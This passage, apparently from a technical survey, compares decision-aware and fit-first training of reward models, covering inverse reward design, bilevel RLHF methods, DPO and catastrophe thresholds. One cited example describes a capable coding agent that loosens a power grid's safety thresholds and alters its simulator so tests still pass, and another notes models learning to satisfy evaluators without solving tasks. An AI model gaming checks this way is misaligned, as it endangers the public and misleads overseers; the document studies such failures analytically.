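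The theory behind the method is less persuasive than the simulations. Sharma and colleagues bound the error of a decision-aware model under new preferences by $\gamma r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.9$ and $r_{\max} = 1$, the bound is 90, but no policy can earn more than 10, so the bound is not evidence that such models transfer badly.

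Someone also has to specify the range of preferences and the separate components $R_k$ in advance, and the learner has to plan for each preference every time it updates the model. In a simulator of HIV treatment with four objectives, the learner had to plan for 13 sets of weights. In the cancer simulator, a simple linear model allowed a planner that took less than a second, while a neural-network planner took about an hour on the same task.

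### Rewards designed for one setting

A reward that induces the right behavior in training can fail when the available options change. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) described this problem well before researchers applied decision-aware losses to reward models. It considers a designer who picks a reward, watches what the robot does in the scenarios she has in mind, and keeps the reward if the behavior is right. Decision-aware training does by calculation what she does informally. The paper illustrates the problem with a small grid world called Lavaland. The training map is 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the designer's reward leads the robot to its target while avoiding grass where possible. The test map also has lava. Because the training map had none, any reward for lava would have produced the same behavior in training, and a robot that maximizes the designer's reward as written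 may drive straight through the lava.

Their remedy is to treat the chosen reward as evidence about what the designer wanted. Write $\tilde w$ for the weights she chose, $w$ for the weights she might really have meant, and $\phi(\xi)$ for the features of a path $\xi$, such as the number of grass squares it crosses. They assume that

$$P(\tilde w \mid w) \propto \exp\big(\eta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\tilde w}[\,w\cdot\phi(\xi)\,]\big),$$

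where the expectation is over the paths that $\tilde w$ induces on the training map and $\eta$ measures how good the designer is at her job. A proxy is likely, in other words, if it leads to truly good behavior in training. Inverting this gives a probability for each possible true reward. Lava remains completely uncertain, and a cautious robot that plans for the worst plausible reward goes around it. In the experiments, such robots entered lava less often than robots that maximized the proxy directly.

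Whether this idea helps with the third action, C, depends on which rewards the system considers. Suppose the system knows that the developer chose a negative $\theta$ with only A and B in view. If it allows C to have any reward, caution leads it to choose B, with no regret. But if it considers only rewards of the form $\theta x$, then every candidate that gives B a higher reward than A gives C the highest reward, and the system picks C with full confidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a set of candidates that includes something close to the true reward. They also note that caution has a drawback, since a robot that avoids unfamiliar terrain will avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava.

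### Stronger optimizers

A more capable optimizer enlarges the decision class even if the rules stay the same, because it can reach outcomes that a weaker one could not. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, by Marklund and colleagues, gives the example of a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. A weak agent does little harm, since causing serious damage takes skill. A very capable one notices that most outages are protective shutdowns, loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Both measures improve, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises.

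They compare two kinds of ignorance. A policy chosen with no information about the environment or human values, such as a randomly initialized network, earns at most $V_0$ on average. An agent that knows the environment thoroughly but maximizes a reward unrelated to human values earns an average true reward of $\bar V$ under the best such reward, with a standard deviation of $\bar\sigma$. In the cases that worry them, $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are close to zero and $V_0$ is much higher. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ and $V_0$.

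A strong optimizer stays above the threshold only if the proxy $\hat r$ carries enough information about the true reward $r^*$:

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; \mathrm{KL}\Big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\big\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2)\Big).$$

Here $\mathrm{Bern}(q)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $q$. The number $p$ is the chance that a fully informed agent could bring about a particular outcome, averaged over possible environments and taken for the most attainable outcome. The theorem has these conditions:

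- The reward depends only on outcomes, and the designer fixes it before the agent learns about its environment.
- The agent knows the environment and finds the policy with the highest proxy reward.
- The true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and they are unrelated to what the agent can attain.

The number of bits the proxy needs is large mainly because of the factor $1/p$. Any one safe outcome will probably be out of reach, so the proxy has to identify many. With a threshold of 0.5, a value of 0.001 for $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$, and a $p$ of one in a billion, the KL term is about 4 bits and the proxy needs about 4 billion bits. No set of human comparisons supplies that much information, though a large reward model could store it. With a $p$ of one in a trillion, the proxy would need 4 trillion bits. Because nobody has measured $p$ for a real system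 and the independence condition is unrealistic for human values, the theorem is more convincing as an account of a mechanism than as a prediction of catastrophe.

The companion result concerns a weak optimizer, which pays a KL penalty for moving away from a uniform mixture of the best uninformed policies. Some of those policies must sometimes turn out better than others. Given that, for any positive limit on information, however small, there is a proxy within the limit and a strength of penalty at which the agent does better than $V_0$. The reason is that a slight amount of optimization changes the true value by about

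$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(\hat r, r^*),$$

so the proxy only has to correlate with the true reward across what the reference policy already does. This guarantees that a suitable proxy and penalty exist. It does not show that a given reward model is safe, or tell a developer which $\beta$ to use.

The same rise and fall occurs with the three actions. Suppose the reference policy takes A and B 49.5 percent of the time each and C 1 percent of the time, and $\theta = -0.5$, the value that was ideal for A and B with a penalty.

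| KL penalty β | Share of C | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Very large (no optimization) | 1% | 1.39 |
| 1 | 2% | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 1.33 |
| 0.2 | 20% | −0.36 |
| 0.1 | 75% | −7.00 |
| None | 100% | −10.00 |

A developer who evaluated this system at $\beta = 1$ would see an improvement and find that the policy almost never takes C. But the same reward model is disastrous under a stronger optimizer. If $\theta$ were 0.4, the true value would only decline toward 1.

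Regret alone would not tell the developer which of these results to call catastrophic, since it counts a missed benefit in the same units as a loss. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose two other points of comparison. The baseline value $V^{\emptyset}$ is what people would have without the agent. The orthogonal value $V^{\perp}$ is that of a course of events unrelated to what people want, such as a city in the game *Minecraft* replaced by random blocks. Performance is catastrophic to degree $\eta$ if it is no higher than

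$$\eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}.$$

In a small grid example, the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that undoes half of what people already had scores 3.9. A robot that knocks over a vase also falls slightly below the baseline. A developer could use this kind of threshold as a constraint in decision-aware training, where a rare disaster might not show up in average regret.

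The lower bound on information applies however the developer chose the parameters, so a decision-aware loss does not by itself avoid it. But the bound requires the proxy to be independent of the environment given the true reward. Decision-aware training violates this condition if it evaluates policies in the environment where they will run, because the evaluations reveal which outcomes the agent can reach. The reward model then does not need a list covering every possible environment. This favors decision-aware training, provided the evaluations use an optimizer as strong as the deployed one.

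### Three replies and what they cost

One response is to mix the two losses, so that training for decisions keeps the model close to the data. In the original problem with A and B, adding $m$ times the squared error to the regret gives a total of $1 + 1.44m$ at the best positive $\theta$, which is 0.4, and about $1.6m$ at a negative $\theta$ just below zero. When $m$ is less than 6.25, the negative $\theta$ has the lower total, so training selects it, and it still leads to C once C is available. When $m$ is greater than 6.25, training selects 0.4 and loses the benefit of decision-aware training. Mixing may work better in problems where the regret changes smoothly, but the developer still has to find the right weight.

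Lee and colleagues tested something similar by adding back part of the error that their projection removes. In the knapsack problem at degree 8, regret was 0.48 percent with none of that error added back, 0.41 percent with a weight of 0.05, and 0.65 percent with a weight of 0.5. They did not vary the weight under changed constraints, where mixing would matter most. *TaskMet* (2023) instead keeps training the model to predict, but uses the decision loss to learn which prediction errors should count most. If the model can predict perfectly, this weighting does not change which model is best. If the model is misspecified, reducing some errors still means increasing others, and the learned weights reflect the decisions used in training.

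Another possibility is to train over many decision classes at once. Suppose C is available in a share $s$ of situations. A positive $\theta$ always has a regret of 1, and a negative $\theta$ has an average regret of $12s$. If C is available less than one time in twelve, minimizing the average still gives a negative $\theta$, and the system takes C whenever it can. Minimizing the worst case gives a positive $\theta$, which has a regret of 1 even when C is unavailable. Broader training therefore requires judging how often rare options will come up and how bad a rare failure may be. It also leaves a limited model less flexibility to fit each class, since one set of parameters has to serve them all.

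The evidence on new decision problems is mixed. Wang, Perrault and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning MDPs from Features*, trained models on some sequential decision problems and tested them on others. Decision-aware training generalized better than fitting in all three kinds of problem they tried. This gives some support to broad training, although new examples of a familiar problem are a milder test than reversed roads. Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2024), in a survey also titled *Decision-Focused Learning*, describe a method that adds up the decision losses of several tasks. The method produced good decisions on those tasks, but they note that nobody could yet train such a model with the aim of generalizing to new tasks.

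Most decision-aware methods require only that the policy the model ranks highest be good in reality. *DT²* (2026) instead trains a simulation to rank a whole set of candidate policies correctly. With A, B and C as the candidates, a positive $\theta$ ranks two of the three pairs correctly and a negative $\theta$ only one, so this criterion would avoid C, but only if the developer had thought to include C among the candidates.

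Developers can retrain whenever the options or the optimizer change, but this takes computing time. In the shortest-path experiments of Lee and colleagues, squared-error fitting took between 6 and 9 seconds, while the decision-aware methods took between 23 and 139. On the knapsack problem, SPO+ reached the 10-minute limit at every degree. For a language model, someone would also have to judge the new policy's outputs each time.

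Marklund and colleagues favor a continuous version, in which the agent keeps learning what people want while it acts. The designer can comment on what the agent does, and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of and pick up evidence from its surroundings. They leave open when this would prevent a catastrophe. Feedback may come too late, because the developer may learn of a new option only when the system uses it. A single evaluation of C would turn $\theta$ positive, but someone has to make it before the system chooses C.

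## Where a measure of good behavior would come from

Evaluating action C requires a measure of how good it is, and decision-aware training needs such a measure for every policy it considers. Planners in operations research can usually calculate it, but developers of reward models cannot, because they would need the ground-truth reward, which they are still trying to learn.

### Costs that a planner can look up

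The shop that loses 5 for each unit short and 1 for each unit left over would lose 15 if it ordered 100 units and customers asked for 103. If the shop counts the customers it turned away, it can also work out what any other order would have cost that day. Ordering 105 units would have cost 2, and ordering 103 would have cost nothing. The shop can therefore score every possible order from one observation of demand.

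Route planning looks more like reward learning, since the planner trains a model to predict the costs themselves. But once the day is over, traffic records show how long each road took, and the planner can add up the cost of every route, including routes that nobody drove. *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning via Neural Optimization Layers for Edge Selection* (2026) defines the regret of a plan $x$ as

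$$\text{Regret}(x;u) = F\big(\text{corr}(x;u);u\big) - F\big(x^*(u);u\big).$$

Here $F$ is the planner's known objective, $u$ is the conditions that occurred, and $x^*(u)$ is the best plan in hindsight. The rule $\text{corr}$ repairs a plan that turns out to be impossible, such as a route over a closed road. Training on this loss requires records of past conditions but no examples of good decisions.

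Reward learning has the same form, with the ground-truth reward $r^*$ in place of the road costs and the policy in place of the route. Unlike the road costs, however, the ground-truth reward is not observed later, either for the answer a chatbot gave or for the answers it did not give. The developer sees only which of two answers a person chose, and can learn from that choice only by assuming something about how people choose.

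A developer who wants a decision loss therefore needs a stand-in $\hat v$ for the ground-truth reward. It could be people's ratings of behavior, the verdicts of a stronger language model, or the scores of a larger reward model. Each can be wrong. Let $e = \hat v - r^*$ be its error, $\pi_{\text{dec}}$ the policy that decision-aware training would reach with the ground-truth reward, and $\hat\pi$ the policy it reaches with the stand-in. Because $\hat\pi$ does at least as well as $\pi_{\text{dec}}$ by the stand-in,

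$$V(\pi_{\text{dec}}) - V(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[e] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{dec}}}[e].$$

An evaluator does harm when it overrates the chosen policy by more than the better one, but overrating both equally does no harm. If the right-hand side is smaller than the decision gap $\delta$, decision-aware training still beats fit-first training when data are unlimited. In the example with actions A and B, where lopsided ratings made $\delta$ equal to 1, the system would still pick B if the evaluator overrated A by 0.9 relative to B, but it would pick A if the evaluator overrated A by 1.1.

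### Objectives the designer already has

A bilevel program trains the policy in an inner problem and adjusts the reward model in an outer one:

$$\max_\theta \; G(\theta,\pi_\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi_\theta \in \arg\max_\pi J_\theta(\pi).$$

$J_\theta$ is the expected score under the reward model, minus any KL penalty, and $G$ is the outer objective. This structure is decision-aware training only if $G$ measures how good the policy really is.

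The optimal reward problem assumes a measure of good behavior. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, took evolutionary success as the outer objective and asked which built-in rewards would lead to it. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, replaced evolution with a human designer and called the reward the designer gives the agent the "internal reward".

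In one experiment, Sorg and colleagues simulated a bird that looks for worms in three dead-end corridors. The objective was to eat as many worms as possible, but the bird could see a worm only when standing on it and could not remember which spots it had already checked. They searched over internal rewards that combined eating with actions the bird had not taken recently. The best one put a weight of 0.989 on those actions and 0.147 on eating.

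| Agent | Worms per 100,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | Fewer than 1 |
| Acting at random | 600 |
| Best internal reward | 7,450 |
| Able to track where worms could be | 11,530 |

This strongly supports rewarding a limited agent for something other than the designer's goal. However, the advantage may not last as agents improve. In another experiment, the bird could see the worms but plan only a few steps ahead. Once it could plan eight steps, rewarding it only for eating was optimal. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, in general, internal rewards help less as an agent's limits loosen.

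The designer in these experiments could count worms, so the objective was known. The objective is also known in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023), which starts from a primary reward, such as one point for reaching a goal, and an auxiliary reward that the designer hopes will speed up learning, such as one for getting closer. The inner problem trains the agent on a learned combination of the two, and the outer problem scores the resulting policy by the primary reward alone. If the auxiliary reward lowers that score, the outer problem can reduce its weight to zero.

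Gupta and colleagues' method is robust to misspecification in a narrower sense than the argument for decision-aware reward models requires. They call an auxiliary reward misspecified if a policy that maximizes the sum of the primary and auxiliary rewards may not maximize the primary reward. An error in the primary reward itself would reach the agent uncorrected. Part of Devidze's *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) assumes even more knowledge, since the expert who designs the rewards already has the optimal policy.

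### What the outer problem optimizes in RLHF

The bilevel methods for RLHF have no primary reward to fall back on. *PARL* allows any evaluation of the policy as its outer objective, but its version for RLHF uses the familiar log-likelihood of people's choices:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y_w,y_l\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

The only difference from the fit-first objective is that the pairs come from the current policy $\pi_\theta$ instead of a fixed dataset. *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* has the same outer loss. It also covers reward shaping, where the outer objective is the true return on the original task. *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity* (Yang, Gao and Yuan, 2025) likewise uses the true return as the outer objective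 for reward shaping and a preference loss for RLHF. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) also keeps the preference loss.

These methods therefore change the data and leave the loss as it was. With a KL penalty, one can see this directly. The earlier formula for the optimal policy rearranges to

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \text{a constant for each prompt},$$

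and the constant cancels in comparisons. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) substitutes this into the outer objective, and the inner problem disappears. What remains is the likelihood of people's choices among the policy's own samples.

Changing the data can still help a lot. In the toy case of short, medium and long answers, comparisons drawn from the new policy would include many more of the long answers that fit-first training got wrong. *PARL* reports that its method needed up to 63 percent fewer samples than earlier methods on simulated robot tasks.

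But a likelihood on fresh data can differ widely from a decision loss. Consider again actions A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 2 and −10, and a reward model that scores them $\theta$, $-\theta$ and $-2\theta$. Let the KL penalty be $\beta = 1$, let the reference policy take each action a third of the time, and let people choose with the Bradley-Terry probabilities. With unlimited data, the results are as follows:

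| How the developer chooses θ | θ | Share of C | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, all pairs equally common | 0.50 | 14% | −0.31 |
| Likelihood, refitted on the current policy's outputs until θ stops changing | 0.32 | 20% | −0.94 |
| Bilevel likelihood, as in the formula above | 0.24 | 23% | −1.27 |
| True value minus the KL penalty | 1.21 | 2% | 0.82 |

Both ways of using the policy's own outputs do worse here than plain fitting. As the policy takes C less often, fewer comparisons show that C is bad, and a larger share are between A and B, which a positive $\theta$ predicts incorrectly. The full bilevel objective has the further problem that it favors a policy that keeps taking C, because it rises when the policy produces pairs whose winner is easy to predict, and comparisons with C are very easy to predict.

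The comparisons also don't show how bad C is, because people reject an action worth −10 about as reliably as one worth −5. If people could report the true reward of each action, $\theta = 1.21$ would be the least-squares fit to its own policy's outputs, by the formula given earlier for the best $\theta$ under a KL penalty. Fitting on the policy's outputs can therefore replace a decision loss, but in this example it requires a measure of how good each output is, which developers lack.

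### The gradient through a policy update

Suppose a developer does have an outer signal. To use it, they must know how changing the reward model would change the policy. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, work this out for a single update. Write $\phi$ for the policy's parameters and $\alpha$ for the step size. The policy takes one step on the reward model's scores, and the chain rule gives the effect of $\theta$ on the value of the updated policy:

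$$\phi' = \phi + \alpha\nabla_\phi J_\theta(\phi), \qquad \nabla_\theta V(\phi') = \alpha\,\big[\nabla_\theta\nabla_\phi J_\theta(\phi)\big]\,\nabla_{\phi'}V(\phi').$$

The bracket describes how the reward model's parameters change the policy's step. The last factor, which only the outer signal can supply, describes whether a change in the policy would improve it.

With actions A and B, let the policy start by taking each half the time, and let $\phi$ be the logit of B. If the outer evaluator assigns the actions values $v_A$ and $v_B$, the gradient is

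$$\frac{dV}{d\theta} = -\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\pi'(B)\,\big(1-\pi'(B)\big)\,(v_B-v_A),$$

where $\pi'(B)$ is the probability of B after the update. At the fit-first value of $\theta = 0.4$, with $\alpha = 1$ and the true values of 1 and 2, this comes to −0.12. Four outer steps of size 1, each starting from the even policy, make $\theta$ negative. When the optimizer simply picked the higher-scoring action, the regret had no slope at 0.4 and gradient descent was stuck. A policy that changes gradually removes that obstacle.

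The factor $v_B - v_A$ sets the direction of every step. If the evaluator mistakenly rates A above B, the same procedure raises $\theta$ just as smoothly, and the system learns the worse action.

Each outer step also requires new evaluations of the updated policy. Zheng and colleagues avoid collecting a second round of data by reusing the old policy's outputs, reweighted by how much more or less likely the new policy is to produce them. Their outer signal was the score in Atari games, which takes almost no effort to obtain. Adding a learned reward to the game score improved performance on most of the games and robot simulations they tried.

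Looking only one update ahead can also mislead, because a reward that helps at first may hurt after a thousand updates. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) considers agents that go through thousands of updates and says that computing the exact gradient through all of them is infeasible. It computes the gradient through a limited number of updates and uses a learned estimate of the value of everything after that.

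The alternative is to differentiate the fully trained policy $\phi^*$. Since the gradient of $J_\theta$ is zero there, *PARL* obtains

$$\frac{\partial\phi^*}{\partial\theta} = -\big[\nabla^2_{\phi\phi}J_\theta\big]^{-1}\,\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}J_\theta.$$

For a policy with a billion parameters, the matrix in brackets has $10^{18}$ entries, so developers would have to approximate its effect without writing it out. Yang and colleagues compare six bilevel algorithms, of which only *PARL* needs second derivatives. The penalty-based method uses only first derivatives but requires training a nearly optimal policy at each outer step.

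### Training a world model by its results

Robotics offers a case where the outer signal exists and the models are large. *DRILL* (Kang, Luo et al., 2026) trains world models, which are networks that predict the video a robot would see after each action. A robot policy can practice inside the predicted video, so it needs less time in a simulator. Developers normally train world models to predict the next frame as accurately as possible. *DRILL* instead updates the policy once from practice in the predicted video, runs the updated policy in the simulator, and adjusts the world model to raise the policy's return there.

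The world model plays the role that a reward model plays in RLHF. The full method, DRILL-IMG, uses the gradient through the policy update. DRILL-VWI, a version that takes less compute, needs no extra simulator runs. It reweights the prediction errors by how often the policy visits a situation, how good the action was compared with others, and how confident the world model is. The table shows results for a policy with 3 billion parameters, averaged over five sets of simulated tasks.

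| Training of the world model | Tasks completed | Pixel error (×10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting frames (WMPO) | 59.4% | 8.4 |
| Rewards for correct predictions (RLVR-World) | 64.7% | 7.2 |
| DRILL-VWI | 69.6% | 9.3 |
| DRILL-IMG | 72.5% | 9.8 |
| RLVR-World, then DRILL-IMG | 75.5% | 8.6 |

The world model with the least accurate pictures produced a much better policy than the usual model did. The best result came from fitting the model first and then training it for the decision, which suggests that developers don't have to choose between the two methods.

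Kang and colleagues also measured whether changes that reduce pixel error would raise the policy's return. In the usual world model, those changes tended to lower it. A developer could in principle run the same test on a reward model, to find out whether fitting human judgments more closely would make the policy better or worse. But each measurement took 7,680 simulator runs, and in RLHF somebody would have to judge one output per run.

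Training also took a lot of compute. DRILL-IMG used 30 simulator runs per outer step, and the main experiment ran on 24 GPUs for about four weeks. To save memory, the method followed the gradient through only two steps of a 50-step imagined sequence. On two small problems where the exact gradient could be computed, the shortened gradient pointed in roughly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of a little over 0.7.

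The same simulators supplied both the outer signal and the test scores, so the measure of success was correct by definition. The experiments show that a decision-aware loss can work at this scale under that condition, but not what happens when the measure has errors. Kang and colleagues did not test the policies on physical robots.

### Judging finished behavior

A defender of decision-aware training can answer that people can recognize good behavior without writing down human values. *PARL* cites the idea from economics that people often do not know what they prefer until they have examples to compare. For example, someone who could not list what makes a good apology may easily pick the better of two.

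This is a good argument for learning from human judgments, which fit-first training also does. Decision-aware training gains an advantage only if the outer judgments are better than the ones used to fit the reward model. They could be better if, for example, a developer fit the reward model to quick comparisons of code and then judged the trained system by whether its programs were still running a month later. An outcome like this could also reveal that a reward model was built on misread choices, as a record of visits to the goal would have done in the three-state example.

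Good outer judgments tend to be slow and expensive, and telling two similar policies apart takes many of them. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and two policies differ by 0.1 on average, a conventional test needs about 1,600 ratings of each policy to detect the difference four times out of five. A developer can collect that many for a final choice between a few candidates, but can hardly do so at every outer step.

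Signals that are easier to obtain also have weaknesses. *From Data to Rewards* (Benechehab, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses the probability that the trained model assigns to a set of high-quality examples. This requires no scores, but it rewards resemblance to the examples, which take a lot of work to write. A larger reward model can correct errors caused by the smaller one's limited capacity. But if developers train it on the same comparisons, it will repeat any mistake about how people choose.

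Language models can also act as the judge. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), one or more models answer general questions about each output, and the probabilities of the desired answers become the reward. Training on this reward gave results similar to training with known correct answers. According to the paper, however, the trained model may learn to satisfy the evaluator without solving the task.

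That warning also applies to human judges, and it is the main reply to the defender. Training on judgments favors whatever the judge overrates. Suppose a developer compares ten equally good policies using a judge whose errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.5. The policy rated highest will be overrated by about 0.8 on average. With a thousand policies, it will be overrated by about 1.6. The effect will be smaller in a gradient search, because neighboring policies have similar errors, but a longer search still has more chances to find behavior that only looks good.

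Collecting new judgments as the policy changes can correct some of this, but the policy also affects what the judges see. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) analyzes training in which developers repeatedly retrain the reward model on the latest policy's outputs, so those outputs influence the reward model's next parameters. The paper shows that training can go badly wrong when the policy's objective ignores this influence, and proposes adding a term that accounts for it.

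Fit-first training also inherits a judge's errors, so the rejoinder does not favor it outright. But with the same judge and family of reward models, decision-aware training always reaches at least as high a judged value, for the same reason that $\kappa_{\text{dec}}$ cannot exceed $\kappa_{\text{fit}}$. Any extra judged value is real if the judge is accurate, but much of it may be overrating if the judge is easily impressed.

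How easily judges are misled depends partly on what they can see. In a blind test by Kang and colleagues, six people compared videos from world models trained in different ways. When they judged visual quality, they had no significant preference for the usual models over DRILL-IMG. When they could also see whether the robot completed its task, they chose DRILL-IMG over the usual model 62 percent of the time.

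## Whether to keep the reward model at all

The case for decision-aware training may also be a case for dropping the reward model. If developers can score behavior well enough to train a reward model on the scores, they could train the policy on those scores directly. Direct training could also choose any policy that a reward model can induce. With unlimited data, a perfect optimizer and the same evaluator, it therefore never does worse than training through a reward model, and it does better whenever no reward model in the family induces the best policy.

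One reason to keep a reward model is that optimizers are imperfect. Sorg and colleagues' simulated bird, for example, ate far more when it was rewarded for more than just eating. But this justifies only rewards that make up for a weak optimizer, so the argument from misspecification needs another defense.

### Optimizing the decision without a model

Operations research has an exact version of the direct method, called sample average approximation. It picks the decision that would have cost least on past data:

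$$\hat w = \arg\min_w \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n c(w,z_i).$$

For the shop with one product, this gives the same order as decision-aware training, whose one parameter can produce any order.

With five products, sample average approximation sets each order separately, whereas in the earlier simulations one parameter moved all five together. Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that the regret of sample average approximation tends to zero even when the model family is misspecified and both model-based methods remain biased.

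Dropping the model makes the estimates noisier, since the shop now estimates five numbers instead of one. If the model is correct, regret is roughly $0.75/n$ for fit-first training, $1.67/n$ for decision-aware training and $8.3/n$ for sample average approximation, which uses no model. Dropping a correct model thus takes about 11 times as much data as fitting it to reach the same regret. But if the model has the wrong standard deviations, sample average approximation has a regret of about 0.8 after ten observations, by the same formula, while the other two methods level off at 6.8 or more. In the simulations, sample average approximation did worst of the three methods when the model was correct and best when it was incorrect.

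The method fails when the right decision depends on circumstances. Suppose a shop records the weather each day, and no two days are exactly alike. A rule that orders exactly what customers asked for on each recorded day has the lowest possible cost on past data, zero, but gives no guidance for tomorrow. Prompts cause the same problem, because a policy could memorize the best answer to every prompt in the data and answer all others at random.

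The usual remedy is to allow only certain rules, such as those that make the order a linear function of temperature. This is harder when decisions are constrained, because the rule must also give a permissible decision in circumstances absent from the training data. Elmachtoub and colleagues note that guaranteeing this requires an intermediate step, which makes the method resemble decision-aware training again.

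Training a language model directly on scores avoids a misspecified reward family. But the language model can represent only a restricted set of rules for turning prompts into responses, and that set can be misspecified instead. Scores also provide less information than a planner gets from demand. A planner who sees a day's demand can evaluate the plans not chosen, whereas a rating of one answer reveals little about the alternatives.

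### How a policy can stand in for a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the objective with a KL penalty. For a reward $r$, let $\pi_r$ be the policy described earlier, which multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and divides the results by their sum, $Z(x)$. For each prompt, the expected reward minus the penalty equals

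$$\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r\big).$$

Only the last term depends on the policy, and it is zero when $\pi = \pi_r$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi_r$ is the best policy. Solving its definition for the reward gives $r = \beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z(x)$. Nobody can easily compute $Z(x)$, which sums over all possible responses, but it cancels in comparisons. Putting the policy $\pi_\phi$ that the developer is training in place of $\pi_r$ leaves a loss that contains no reward model:

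$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\phi) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}\right).$$

The policy's implied reward is $\hat r_\phi = \beta\log(\pi_\phi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and people prefer one answer to another 73 percent of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of one point. To match this gap, the policy has to raise the odds of the better answer against the worse one by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, relative to the reference policy. Training pushes hardest on the pairs that the implied reward ranks wrongly.

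In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat RLHF with a separate reward model at controlling sentiment, summarizing and answering single questions.

DPO removes a stage of training, but it does not make training decision-aware. Its loss is the fit-first likelihood with $\hat r_\phi$ in place of $r_\theta$, and it never measures how good the policy's outputs are. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, show what a decision-aware loss would do differently. Write $\Delta r$ for the difference in reward between two responses. If the policy family can represent the best policy for each reward model, then, up to a constant factor, the two kinds of training change the reward model's parameters in the directions

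$$\text{decision-aware: } \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(\Delta r^*-\Delta r_\theta)\,\nabla_\theta\Delta r_\theta\big],$$

$$\text{likelihood: } \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\mu}\big[(\sigma(\Delta r^*)-\sigma(\Delta r_\theta))\,\nabla_\theta\Delta r_\theta\big].$$

The decision-aware direction averages over responses from the policy that the reward model induces, while the likelihood direction averages over whatever distribution $\mu$ the comparisons came from. The likelihood also applies $\sigma$ to each reward difference, which flattens large differences and is why comparisons barely showed how bad action C was. The decision-aware direction depends on the unknown $r^*$, however, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no well-founded and practical replacement for the likelihood.

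### Which family is wrong

Shi and colleagues compare DPO with two-stage training, meaning fit-first training of a separate reward model followed by policy optimization. The earlier actions A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 2 and −10, illustrate their results. Let $\beta = 1$, let the reference policy take each action a third of the time, and let all pairs be equally common in the comparisons. A limited reward family contains only the scores $\theta x$, where $x$ is 1, −1 and −2 for the three actions. A limited policy family contains only policies with probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta x}$. An unlimited family contains every reward or every policy. With unlimited data, the true values are:

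| Reward family | Policy family | Two-stage training | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Unlimited | Limited | 0.82 | −0.31 |
| Limited | Unlimited | −0.31 | 1.73 |
| Limited | Limited | −0.31 | −0.31 |

When only the policy family is limited, two-stage training learns exactly how bad C is and then finds the best policy available. DPO has to fit all the comparisons with a single $\theta$, so it arrives at the same policy as plain fitting did earlier. When only the reward family is limited, DPO keeps the information about C that the separate reward model loses.

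Shi and colleagues compare two-stage training with DPO, measuring performance by expected true reward minus the KL penalty. They prove that the methods perform equally well if the reward family contains the true reward and the policy family contains the optimal policy. If only the reward family meets its condition, two-stage training does at least as well as DPO. If only the policy family does, DPO does at least as well as two-stage training. If neither does, the methods still perform equally well when the two families can express the same rewards, but either can do better when one family can express more than the other.

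Decision-aware training of the limited reward model would give a true value of 0.82 in both of the table's last two rows. When the policy is limited too, no method can do better by Shi and colleagues' measure. But when the policy family is unlimited, DPO reaches 1.73 using only comparisons, while decision-aware training also needs a measure of good behavior. The objection is therefore strongest when the reward model is the weak part of the system, which is also when premise 3 implies the largest gain.

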